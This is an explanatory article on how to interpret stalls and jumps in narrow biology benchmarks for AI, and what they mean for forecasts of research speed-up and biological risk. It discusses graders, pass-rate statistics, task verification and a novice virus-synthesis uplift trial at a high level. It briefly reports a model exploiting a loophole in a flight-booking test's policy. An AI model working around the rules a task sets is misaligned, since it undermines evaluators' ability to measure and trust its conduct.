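# Reading Stalls and Jumps in Narrow Scientific Benchmarks for AI Risk Forecasting

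## What do narrow scientific benchmarks measure, and why do risk forecasters watch them?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. Narrow scientific benchmarks cover one kind of laboratory data or one field, such as gene activity in slices of tissue or troubleshooting in virology. Many test agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, running code and using tools. An assay is a laboratory measurement method, and an assay-level benchmark covers only data from one assay or a small family of assays.

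AI companies release new models every few months, and benchmark builders test many of them on the same tasks. Scores on narrow benchmarks often rise unevenly. Several releases in a row bring no detectable rise (a stall), and then one brings a rise well above the earlier average (a jump). Risk forecasters have to decide how much to read into these stalls and jumps, which depends on what the scores measure. The easiest way to find that out is to follow a single task.

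### One task, from data to grade

Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the 146 tasks in *SpatialBench* from real analyses of spatial transcriptomics data. Spatial transcriptomics measures which genes are active in a tissue and where. One dataset can hold more than a million cells, and most laboratories need a computational specialist to interpret it. The team works at LatchBio, a San Francisco company that builds and tests AI agents for biology.

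One of the ten published tasks uses data from Xenium, a commercial instrument for this kind of measurement. Some of the "cells" in any such dataset are debris or spots where the instrument picked up almost no RNA, so an analyst removes them before doing anything else. The task provides a snapshot of the data from just before this filtering, with a short instruction to remove cells with very low total counts of RNA molecules and return the number of remaining cells in a field named `cells_after_filtering`. The instruction, as printed, doesn't give a cutoff.

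A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to open the file. The harness is the software around the model: its prompts, its tools, the loop that controls it, the environment where its code runs, and the limits on time and tokens. *scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a sister benchmark for single-cell data, describes a very plain harness. The model writes a reply containing a block of code. The harness extracts the code, runs it, and sends the printed output back to the model, which writes more code or records its answer. Each round is one step. An agent gets at most 100 steps, five minutes for any one command and, by default, ten minutes for the whole task. On SpatialBench, the Claude and GPT models usually needed only two or three steps. Any test on such a task therefore evaluates the model and the harness working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for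 AI agents* says of agent evaluations in general.

The grader is the rule, program or model that decides whether an answer passes. For a cell count, it is a few lines of code. In Workman and colleagues' example configuration, the correct count is 1,374,915, and the grader accepts any number within 50 of it. It does not check the agent's code or reasoning. An agent that finds the right number but returns it in the wrong format fails.

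The tolerance of 50 cells in 1.4 million is less than 0.004%. Workman and colleagues chose it so that an agent that drops cells with fewer than 10 molecules and one that drops cells with 10 or fewer both pass, while one that discards 40% of the data fails. An agent that picks a cutoff of 15 passes if hardly any cells lie between 10 and 15, but if many do, it scores zero for a choice that some analysts would defend. The team later wrote a rule for scBench that when the instruction leaves the method open, the tolerance must cover every reasonable choice, and that it may be tight only when the data are clean enough for valid methods to agree. The published example does not show whether the Xenium task meets that rule.

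Other SpatialBench graders check multiple-choice answers, compare a list of genes with a reference list, or measure the overlap between two sets of labels. All are deterministic programs, so they are fast, cheap and repeatable. But they can be brittle, as both Anthropic and the SpatialBench team acknowledge, because they may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Human experts and language models can grade more flexibly, but experts are slow and expensive, and a language model may grade the same answer differently the second time.

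Since a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, the SpatialBench team ran each task three times. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader accepts, averaged over tasks:

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K}s_{i,r}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks (146 for SpatialBench), $K$ is the number of attempts at each task (3), and $s_{i,r}$ is 1 if attempt $r$ at task $i$ passes and 0 if it fails. An agent that gets the Xenium count right in two of three attempts scores 2/3 on that task. Agents that would be very different laboratory assistants can therefore have the same pass rate. An agent with a pass rate of 40% might reliably solve 40% of the tasks and never solve the rest, or it might solve every task two times in five.

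### Analysing, answering, predicting

SpatialBench gives an agent data from a completed experiment, and the agent has to find the answer that a competent analyst would find in the same file. scBench works the same way, as does *EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026), which covers epigenomics, the study of the chemical marks and packaging on DNA that help control which genes are active. All three benchmarks are meant to exclude tasks that an agent could pass on textbook knowledge alone.

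Virology experts wrote and reviewed the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of practical virology knowledge. It has no dataset to analyse. Passing requires the knowledge of an experienced virologist, including what probably went wrong with a failed experiment.

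A third kind of benchmark tests the prediction of experimental results. De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AssayBench*, assembled 1,920 entries from published CRISPR screens, experiments in which researchers alter thousands of genes and record which alterations change some trait of the cell, such as its survival under a drug. The model gets a description of the screen without the results and must rank the 100 genes most likely to matter. The score, which has no pass mark, is 0 for a ranking no better than chance and 1 for the ideal ranking. Because the results are already published, a model may have been trained on them, so De Brouwer and colleagues also collected 19 screens from publications after September 2025.

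The kind of task matters to a forecaster at least as much as the scientific field. An agent that analyses data well saves analysts time. One that predicts results well could let a laboratory skip experiments. One that troubleshoots well helps anyone stuck on a lab procedure, including people trying to do harm.

### The two forecasts

One forecast concerns when AI will markedly speed up research. The announcement of LatchBio's *SpatialBench* describes the hope that a scientist could point an agent at raw data, ask a question in plain language, and get results in hours instead of weeks. De Brouwer and colleagues look further ahead to a "virtual cell", a computer model that could predict the effects of a genetic or chemical intervention before researchers try it. They expect such models to accelerate early drug discovery substantially. Forecasters have to estimate when time savings like these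 will be large and common enough to change the pace of a whole field.

The other forecast concerns when AI will materially help people cause biological harm. Forecasters look at uplift, which is how much more people achieve with AI help than without it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and estimated that it would rise to 1.5% if language models had several new capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The higher estimate therefore depends partly on a narrow test, but the fivefold increase reflects all the capabilities together and can't be attributed to the test alone. *AI and biological risk* forecasts dates instead, using benchmarks, red-teaming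 (experts probing a model for dangerous help) and simulated uplift trials to judge when models will cross the danger thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves.

### From a score to an effect on the world

Both forecasts rely on the same three inferences, any of which can be wrong. A benchmark score is evidence of ability in a domain, that ability is a reason to expect usefulness in real work, and that usefulness is a reason to expect an effect on the world.

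A benchmark score can understate or overstate a model's ability. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for. Scores that overstate ability are harder to spot. Some SpatialBench data files contain results left over from earlier steps of the analysis. Opus 4.5 passed 56.6% of the runs in which it checked the part of the file that stores these results, and 30.7% of the runs in which it didn't. A good analyst would check there too, and Workman and colleagues count this as productive exploration. But finding a stored result is a different skill from computing one, and a pass rate doesn't distinguish between them. When the same group built scBench, they removed stored results that would have given the answer away.

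Even if the ability is real, it may be of little use, because a snapshot task is one step of a longer job. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right about 35% of the time. Analysts also revise earlier steps, such as by returning to the quality filter after a bad clustering result. An agent that could do the same would succeed more than 35% of the time, while one that could not might build on its own mistake. The SpatialBench team acknowledges this limitation of its benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* says more broadly that few tests had convincingly assessed the judgement calls in computational research, such as when to revise an assumption or when a result is solid enough to act on. *LifeSciBench*, also from OpenAI, claims that no existing life-science benchmark had the breadth and depth to measure proficiency in professional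 settings. Both documents introduce a new benchmark, which gave OpenAI a reason to criticize the old ones, but the criticism is still fair.

The clearest case of strong benchmark scores failing to carry over to practical work comes from a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading language models of the time, chosen for their strong results on biology benchmarks. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The confidence interval runs from a large drop in success to a 2.6-fold increase, and the participants with language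 models tended to get further through the individual procedures. Even so, the result was far from what the benchmark scores had led people to expect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the outcome in advance. The median prediction for the group with language models was 27%, and the virologists, who know the work best, predicted 40%.

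One reason for the gap, according to Hong and colleagues, is that tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test cover knowledge and short on-screen tasks. The tests don't measure manual skill or the user's ability to get the right answer from the model and recognise a wrong one.

Finally, even a useful AI capability may have little effect in the world. Faster data analysis, for example, does little for a laboratory whose experiments take months. Parry and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how much a capability gain raises the risk of harm. They asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without. On that assumption, the median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because an attack also needs intent,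 materials and much else that no language model supplies. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* traces the steps from capability tests to expected annual deaths and stresses that the assumptions along the way need better evidence.

### Why forecasters use them anyway

This chain of inference has three weak links, so forecasters would prefer direct measurements of uplift, but hardly any exist. Hong and colleagues describe their trial as the largest public one of its kind. They say that earlier hands-on studies were rare, and either had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. Their own trial took 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. It ended in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026.

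Narrow benchmarks are far cheaper by comparison. On average, an attempt at a SpatialBench task took 1 to 3.5 minutes and cost 2 to 19 US cents, depending on the model. At the average price for Opus 4.5, three attempts at all 146 tasks would cost about $63 and take about 15 hours if run one after another. Muralidharan and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and harness on their 106 epigenomics tasks, with three attempts at each task, for a total of 5,088 runs in a single study.

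New tests also appear frequently. LatchBio alone announced nine biology benchmarks in November 2026, on subjects including proteomics, rare diseases, antibody development and the surveillance of respiratory viruses, and on December 1 it added a collection of 80 of its hardest tasks. The other attraction of these tests is that they are specific. A narrow benchmark can show that a model now filters spatial data properly but still misidentifies cell types, while a general science exam might show only that the model has become better at biology. A forecaster considering a particular route to faster drug discovery or to a dangerous virus can therefore check each step on that route separately.

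Trial results do change opinions. After respondents to Parry and colleagues' survey learned how the novices had done, their median estimate of outbreak risk for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. But a forecaster who relied only on trials would be judging each generation of models on evidence about an earlier one.

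## What does a stall followed by a jump look like in one benchmark?

SpatialBench scores appeared to stall and then jump in 2026, but most of the jump disappears when the same models are compared on the same tasks. In May, LatchBio found that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored no better than the models they replaced. Two months later, Anthropic reported 72.5% for Claude Opus 5, about 20 points above the Opus model that LatchBio had tested in May. The tasks and some of the test conditions changed between those two scores.

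### The scores from December to September

In December 2025, Workman and colleagues tested models on 146 tasks in a minimal harness. Opus 4.5 led with 38.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 34.0%. Opus 4.5 scored 61.7% in LatchBio's own harness, so scores from different harnesses don't belong on one trend line.

By May the benchmark had 159 tasks. LatchBio's *New Frontier Models Are Faster, Not More Reliable, at Spatial Biology* compares two new models with their predecessors. Each model made three attempts at each task, or 477 in total. GPT-5.5 passed 275 attempts (57.65%) and GPT-5.4 passed 274 (57.44%), while Opus 4.7 passed 250 (52.41%) and Opus 4.6 passed 252 (52.83%). GPT-5.5 finished in about half the time GPT-5.4 took, but the pass rate doesn't measure speed.

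These flat comparisons came after a steep rise. Opus 4.6 scored 14 points higher in May than Opus 4.5 had in December, and GPT-5.4 scored 23 points higher than GPT-5.2. The 13 extra tasks can't explain the whole rise. If LatchBio had left the original 146 tasks unchanged and Opus 4.5 had passed every attempt at the new ones, its score would have risen only to 43.4%. The rest could reflect better models, revisions to the old tasks or a different harness, which the May article doesn't specify.

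The later scores come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models to describe how it tested them. On May 28, Anthropic reported 53.3% for the new Opus 4.8 and 51.4% for Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.7 score was within about a point of LatchBio's figure. In June, Anthropic switched to SpatialBench Verified, a subset of 115 tasks, and the scores rose sharply. They kept rising in the cards for Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September.

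| Date | Tester | Tasks | Harness | Pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Workman and colleagues | 146 | Minimal | GPT-5.2 34.0%, Opus 4.5 38.4% |
| May 2026 | LatchBio | 159 | Not specified | Opus 4.7 52.4%, Opus 4.6 52.8%, GPT-5.4 57.4%, GPT-5.5 57.7% |
| May 28, 2026 | Anthropic | Unfiltered set, number not specified | Command line, package installation, no extended thinking | Sonnet 4.6 48.7%, Opus 4.7 51.4%, Opus 4.8 53.3%, Mythos Preview 53.8% |
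| June 2026 | Anthropic | 115 verified | Command line, package installation | Sonnet 4.6 60.0%, Mythos Preview 63.5%, Opus 4.8 66.6%, Mythos 5 69.2% |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | 115 verified | Command line, file editor, package installation | Sonnet 5 67.8%, Opus 5 72.5% |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | 115 verified | As in July, but with restricted package installation | Mythos 5.1 77.6% |

Opus, Sonnet and Mythos are separate lines of Claude models, so Mythos 5.1 is not a newer version of Opus 5. "Extended thinking" is a setting that lets a model write out long reasoning before it acts.

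### How 159 tasks became 115

LatchBio had found that some of its task instructions left out decisions that changed the answer, and that some graders had tolerances too narrow to accept every valid analysis. LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench* describes a task about two genes in bone tissue. A human expert reached the intended biological conclusion and reported a correlation of 0.85 between the genes, but failed because the grader's reference answer was 0.62.

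To find such tasks, LatchBio asked six experts to solve all 159 using only the instructions and data that an agent gets. They passed 94, or 59.1%, barely above GPT-5.5's score on the same tasks. But the experts worked through five or six problems a day for a week, and LatchBio attributes some of the failures to haste. It therefore gave the 65 failed tasks to a larger pool of 28 experts, who each had about three tasks and two days to finish them. They solved another 21. The 115 verified tasks are the ones that at least one expert solved in either round.

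The second round also included ten tasks that experts had solved in the first, and new experts solved eight of them. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the two failures show that a task solved once won't always be solved again. Workman (2026) explains in *Verifiable Environments for AI in Biology* that verification means an expert could reconstruct a passing answer, which need not be the only scientifically correct one. A failure also doesn't prove that a task is faulty, since some of the 44 excluded tasks may be sound but too hard to finish in two days. If so, the verified subset is easier as well as cleaner.

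Scores rose by 11.6 points on average when LatchBio restricted its results to the verified tasks, even though the models hadn't changed. If Anthropic's May test used the 159-task version, Opus 4.8 passed about 19% of its attempts at the 44 excluded tasks, compared with 66.6% on the 115 verified tasks.

LatchBio also found that the models kept their relative order. That didn't quite hold in Anthropic's tests, where Mythos Preview was half a point ahead of Opus 4.8 on the old tasks and three points behind on the verified ones. The reversal is weak evidence, because Anthropic took Mythos Preview's verified score from a "one-episode-variant run", apparently a single attempt at each task.

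### Where the 20 points came from

Anthropic's own figures put the rise from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 at 21.1 points. Opus 4.8 has a score on both task sets, so it can serve as a bridge:

$$
72.5-51.4=\underbrace{(53.3-51.4)}_{\text{Opus 4.7 to 4.8, old tasks}}+\underbrace{(66.6-53.3)}_{\text{Opus 4.8, old to verified tasks}}+\underbrace{(72.5-66.6)}_{\text{Opus 4.8 to 5, verified tasks}}
$$

The three parts are 1.9, 13.3 and 5.9 points. Nearly two thirds of the rise therefore occurred between two tests of the same model.

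This split depends on which model is used as the bridge, because the change of tasks raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 11.3 points and Mythos Preview's by 9.7. The cleanest comparison would use Opus 4.7's score on the verified tasks, but Anthropic doesn't give that score in its June, July or September cards. Adding the smallest and largest of the three shifts to Opus 4.7's old score of 51.4% gives a rough estimate of 61% to 65%. On that estimate, Opus 5 scores about 8 to 11 points higher than Opus 4.7 on the same tasks, a substantial gain but only about half of the apparent one.

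Without the missing score, we cannot tell whether the verified tasks favour newer models. Old and new models may fail an ambiguous task equally often, while only the new ones solve clearer tasks. Removing the ambiguous task would then widen the gap between their scores. Part of that increase would come from a real difference in ability that the faulty tasks had hidden, but the bridge calculation would count it as an effect of the change in tasks.

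The test conditions may also have changed. Anthropic states that it ran the May tests without extended thinking, but the June description of the same group of tests has no such statement. If the setting changed, that change accounts for some of the 13.3 points. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview have exactly the same scores in both cards on SingleCellBench, Anthropic's name for LatchBio's single-cell benchmark, which suggests that Anthropic copied the old results and regarded them as still comparable. But the matching scores don't show that the new SpatialBench runs used the old settings.

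A smaller version of the same problem affects the 5.9-point difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic's list of tools includes a file editor in July but not in June, and its score for Opus 4.8 is the same in both months, so Opus 5 may have had a tool that Opus 4.8 lacked. An editor probably matters little to an agent that can already write files from the command line, but nobody has published a comparison of scores with and without one.

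The verified tasks alone show hardly any jump. The best score rose from 66.6% to 69.2%, then to 72.5% and 77.6%, in steps of 2.6, 3.3 and 5.1 points. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released on June 30, fell between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The steps grow, but three are too few to establish an acceleration.

### How precise is a score on 115 tasks?

LatchBio could have written a different set of tasks of the same kind, and a model would have scored a little higher or lower on them. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance variation. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent tasks, with one attempt at each, it is

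$$
\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{115}}\approx0.043
$$

A score of 70% on 115 tasks has a standard error of about 4.3 points and a 95% confidence interval that extends about 8 points to either side. The difference between two such scores is less certain than either score, because both contain errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{4.3^2+4.3^2}$, or about 6 points. The gain of 5.9 points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is about one standard error. Two equally good models would score at least that far apart about a third of the time.

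That calculation is too pessimistic, because it treats the models as if each had faced its own random set of tasks. In fact both faced the same 115, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this fact. It takes the difference between the two models on each task and then averages the differences, so that much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. If the two models' results correlate across tasks with coefficient $r$, and each score has standard error SE, then

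$$
\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\text{SE}\sqrt{2(1-r)}
$$

With no correlation, this gives the 6 points above. A correlation of 0.5 gives 4.3 points, and 0.8 gives 2.7. The gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would pass the usual 95% test if the correlation were above roughly 0.75.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each model made one attempt per task and Opus 5 passed seven more tasks than Opus 4.8. If it gained ten tasks and lost three, the standard error is 3.1 points and the gain is about twice as large. If it gained 25 and lost 18, the standard error is 5.7 points and the same net gain could easily be luck. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the averages in a system card, but they could from a list of passes and failures by task.

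### What more attempts can and can't fix

Testing a model several times on each task reduces the noise between attempts, but not the luck in the choice of tasks. With $K$ attempts at each task,

$$
\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{tasks}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{attempts}}}{K}\right)}
$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{tasks}}$ is the variance in the model's chance of success from task to task, and $\sigma^2_{\text{attempts}}$ is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Only the second term shrinks as $K$ grows.

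The December results show how little extra attempts can improve precision. Workman and colleagues averaged Opus 4.5's results over three attempts at each task and reported a 95% interval of 31.3% to 45.4%, which implies a standard error of about 3.6 points. A single attempt at each task would have given about 4.0 points, and unlimited attempts would still have left about 3.4, because roughly 70% of the variance came from differences between tasks.

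When a model makes the same mistake every time, the second and third attempts add almost no information. One task in the May tests asks what share of genes differs between male and female donors in a dataset of nerve tissue. The right answer is about 1.2%, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each answered 93.876% in all three attempts because they treated thousands of spots of tissue from eight people as if each came from a different person.

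Extra attempts help much more with the narrower question of whether one model does better than another on these particular tasks, because the choice of tasks is then not a source of error, leaving only the noise between attempts. Anthropic's verified scores, other than the one for Mythos Preview, are consistent with five attempts at each task (for example, 417 passes in 575 attempts is 72.5%). If attempts varied about as much as they did for Opus 4.5 in December, the standard error of the difference between two models is only about 1.5 points. Opus 5's lead of 5.9 points over Opus 4.8 is nearly four times that, so Opus 5 almost certainly did better on these 115 tasks, unless the harness helped it. A forecaster needs to know whether it would lead by a similar margin on another 115 tasks, which is much less certain.

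A model's score on the same tasks can change when the test environment changes slightly. For the September card, Anthropic restricted agents' access to software packages and websites and reran several models on BioMysteryBench, a test in which agents must work out facts such as which virus infected a sample. On the tasks that human experts had failed to solve, Sonnet 5 rose from 34.1% to 39.4% and Mythos 5 fell from 46.5% to 44.7%. Anthropic describes the new scores as within the noise of the old ones. That is reasonable, but a five-point change in an unchanged model is about as large as the gains at issue on SpatialBench.

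### Tasks that share a dataset

These formulas assume that the tasks are independent, and some SpatialBench tasks clearly aren't. In a second task built on the same male and female donors, agents have to determine whether ten housekeeping genes, which nearly all cells need, differ between the sexes. None should, but the agents flagged nine or ten of them, again because they counted spots instead of people. A model that learns to count people would probably pass both tasks at once, so the pair provides less information than two unrelated tasks would.

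Statisticians allow for this by clustering, which means treating related tasks as a group. If tasks come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With an illustrative group size of five and correlation of 0.2, 115 tasks give as much information as about 64 independent ones, and the standard error at 70% rises from 4.3 to 5.7 points. An accurate correction would need the dataset behind each task and the results for each model.

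A paired comparison doesn't remove the problem, because the gains can also be clustered. Opus 5's seven extra tasks would be fairly good evidence of broad improvement if they came from seven datasets, but if five came from one dataset, those five might reflect just one thing the model learned.

### Was the stall real?

Suppose a new model really is 5 points better than its predecessor at tasks of this kind. On 159 tasks, with pass rates around 55%, the unpaired standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points, so the measured gain would be zero or negative about one time in five. A forecaster who sees one flat comparison therefore can't rule out a real gain of ordinary size.

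LatchBio had two flat comparisons, one for each company. If the comparisons were independent, two real gains of 5 points would both go undetected only about one time in thirty, but both pairs of models were tested on the same 159 tasks. If those tasks happened to include few of the kind at which models had improved, neither comparison would show the improvement.

Pairing the results by task strengthens the evidence for a stall. With a correlation of 0.7 between the old and new models' results, a real gain of 5 points would fail to show up only about one time in twenty. On the 159 tasks tested, noise between attempts could shift the difference by only 3 or 4 points in either direction, so it is safe to conclude that neither new model was much better on those tasks. Concluding that neither was better at spatial analysis in general would take more evidence. An unpaired comparison would need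 roughly 1,550 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5 points at the usual 95% confidence level.

Faulty tasks also make gains harder to see. If a model improves by 5 points on the 115 verified tasks and not at all on the other 44, its overall score rises by only 3.6 points.

The scores by technology are weak evidence of hidden progress. LatchBio found that Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 11.1 points on data from Xenium instruments, tied with it on one other technology and trailed on three. LatchBio suggests that the new models may be "locally stronger" on some groups of tasks, but these groups are small. In December, the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's Xenium score extended 16.5 points to either side. With five technologies to compare, an 11-point difference on one of them is unremarkable.

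### LatchBio's explanation of the stall

LatchBio concluded in May that future improvements in spatial biology were "unlikely to come from general reasoning gains alone". Its scientists had read the agents' work and found the same analysis errors in old and new models. The company thought models would need explicit training in statistical design, the quirks of each measurement technology and other specialist knowledge. Workman, LatchBio's chief technology officer, said in his talk that models could not be trusted with this kind of work without focused additional training. LatchBio has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it builds specialised benchmarks and agents, but the errors are still real.

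Between May 28 and September 1, the best score among Anthropic's models on the verified tasks rose by 11 points, from 66.6% for Opus 4.8 to 77.6% for Mythos 5.1. This increase is nearly twice the unpaired standard error and far more than the noise between attempts can explain, so it was a mistake to read the May article as a forecast of flat scores. Mythos 5.1 also had more limited access to software packages.

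But LatchBio's claim was about the cause of future gains, and the later scores don't show whether it was right. Anthropic may have trained its models on spatial data, or the models may have improved in general. Workman expects competition between developers to raise scores on whatever LatchBio measures, and that competition gives them a reason to train for these tasks specifically. He also notes that Anthropic adopted the benchmarks for its model cards without coordinating with LatchBio in advance.

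SingleCellBench offers a partial test of LatchBio's explanation. General improvements in reasoning should help about as much with single-cell data as with spatial data, whereas training on spatial methods should mainly help with spatial data. From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.1, scores rose by 11.0 points on the verified spatial tasks and by only 3.7 points on the 195 single-cell tasks. This fits the explanation, but the difference between the two gains is about as large as its unpaired standard error, and faulty single-cell tasks could be holding down the single-cell score.

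LatchBio's *scBench Updates*, from the same period, suggests the opposite. It reports "steady improvement in generic data analysis ability" on the single-cell benchmark, with models exploring the data more thoroughly before choosing a method. Gemini 3.1 doubled its predecessor's accuracy, Opus 4.7 improved modestly, and GPT-5.5 showed no significant gain. If general habits such as looking at the data first help with one kind of assay, they should help with the other.

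General reasoning and specialist knowledge are also less distinct than LatchBio's conclusion suggests. Counting people instead of spots is a specialist's habit, but a model that calculates that 93% of genes differ between the sexes could use ordinary biological knowledge to identify the figure as absurd and look for the mistake. LatchBio's reviewers rejected the result because it was absurd, and a model might learn to do the same without extra training in spatial statistics.

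## Why can steady improvement show up as stalls and jumps?

A benchmark score can stay flat for several releases and then jump even if each new model improves by the same amount. This is partly because a pass rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so steady progress appears as a curve. The choice of tasks and the grader can bend the curve further. But a real jump in ability would look much the same on a chart of scores.

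### Equal gains in ability, unequal gains in score

Test designers usually assume that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the question. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the standard formula, the logistic function, as researchers apply it to AI benchmarks:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ sets how steeply the score climbs. If $a=1$ and ability rises one unit at a time, from four units below the difficulty to two units above it, the score goes 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%. The first step adds 3 points and the fifth adds 23, though ability rises by the same amount in each. On a benchmark of 115 tasks, the model passes only three or four more tasks after the first step, a gain that sampling noise can easily hide.

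The curve is steeper when the tasks are similar in difficulty, because models become able to solve them all at about the same time. The table compares a benchmark of equally hard tasks with one whose tasks are spread evenly over eight units of difficulty around the same average.

| Ability minus average difficulty | Score, equally hard tasks | Score, widely spread tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 9% |
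| −3 | 5% | 16% |
| −2 | 12% | 27% |
| −1 | 27% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |

Between −4 and −2, a model gains 10 points on the first benchmark and 18 on the second. Between −1 and 1, it gains 46 points on the first and 24 on the second.

This curve is a poor explanation for the flat SpatialBench scores of May 2026. The new models passed between 52% and 58% of their attempts, close to where the curve is steepest. With $a=1$, a gain of 0.2 units of ability adds about 5 points at a score of 50% but only 1 point at 5%, so steady progress should have been easy to see in the range where LatchBio saw none. The curve doesn't explain the growing steps on the verified tasks either. In units of ability, the rises of 2.6, 3.3 and 5.1 points are 0.12, 0.16 and 0.27, so the growth is slightly more pronounced than it is in points.

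Scores can plateau halfway up the scale if a benchmark has a gap in difficulty between its easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are three units below a model's ability and half are three units above it. The model scores 50%, and a gain of one unit in ability adds only 5 points. The next three units add 8, 12 and 12 points. SpatialBench may have had a gap like this, since Opus 4.8 passed two thirds of its attempts at the verified tasks and probably only about a fifth at the other 44.

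### Chains of steps

The curve bends more sharply when a task has many steps and one mistake spoils the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and the agent never repairs a mistake, it completes all $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. For ten steps, per-step success rates of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% give pass rates of about 11%, 35%, 60% and 90%. Raising the per-step rate from 80% to 90% therefore roughly triples the pass rate, though it only halves the errors per step.

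If the reliability of each step follows the logistic curve, it rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99% as ability increases one unit at a time. The pass rate on ten-step tasks then rises from 0.1% to 4%, 28%, 62%, 83% and 94%. The largest gain from one unit of ability is a third of the scale for ten-step tasks, compared with less than a quarter for a single step.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around and ask how many steps a model can complete at a given success rate $s$:

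$$H_s(p)\approx\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 7-step task. With 99% reliability per step, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, and with 99.9%, about 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of 9 points and then 0.9 points, which looks like a slowdown, even though each gain makes the tasks the model can complete about ten times longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same idea to time. If an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. The agent can then reach an 80% success rate only on tasks up to about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

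Low scores on long biology tasks fit this pattern. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes SpatialBench-Long, a set of 24 tasks in which an agent must get from raw or nearly raw data to a scientific conclusion. One task is to find which gene programmes mark the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its distant metastases. The best combinations of model and harness passed 8 of 72 attempts, or 11.1%. Diks and colleagues attribute the failures more to accumulating errors in analysis than to a lack of biological knowledge. If every task were a chain of ten independent steps, 11% would correspond to a reliability of 80% per step, and a model that made half as many errors would score 35% without any breakthrough. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on another benchmark, BixBench3, fell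 as the chain of analysis lengthened, though the datasets also grew.

SpatialBench itself should suffer less from compounding, since Workman and colleagues built each task around a single step.

Real agents also break both assumptions behind $p^n$. Some repair their mistakes, while others become less reliable as they go on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, told them which word to look up at each turn, and had them keep a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of an unbroken run of correct answers fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further. A model of this kind that makes fewer errors therefore also sees fewer of its own errors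 in that record, which further improves its accuracy.

### One missing rule

Models keep failing some tasks until they learn one particular thing. The clearest example is the comparison of male and female donors in LatchBio's May review, where the models treated spots of tissue, rather than people, as separate samples. The dataset covers 24,919 genes and about 10,000 spots from three women and five men. The Claude and GPT models all made this mistake and called 92% to 94% of genes different, compared with about 1.2% in an analysis by donor.

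The error is so large because spots from the same donor resemble each other, and each donor contributes about 1,250 of them. If the correlation between spots from the same donor is only 0.01, the true standard error is $\sqrt{1+1249\times0.01}$, or about 3.7 times what the agent calculates. A gene with no sex difference would then pass the usual 95% test about 59% of the time instead of 5%. With a correlation of 0.3, it would pass 92% of the time. A model that writes better code but still runs this test will still get the wrong answer.

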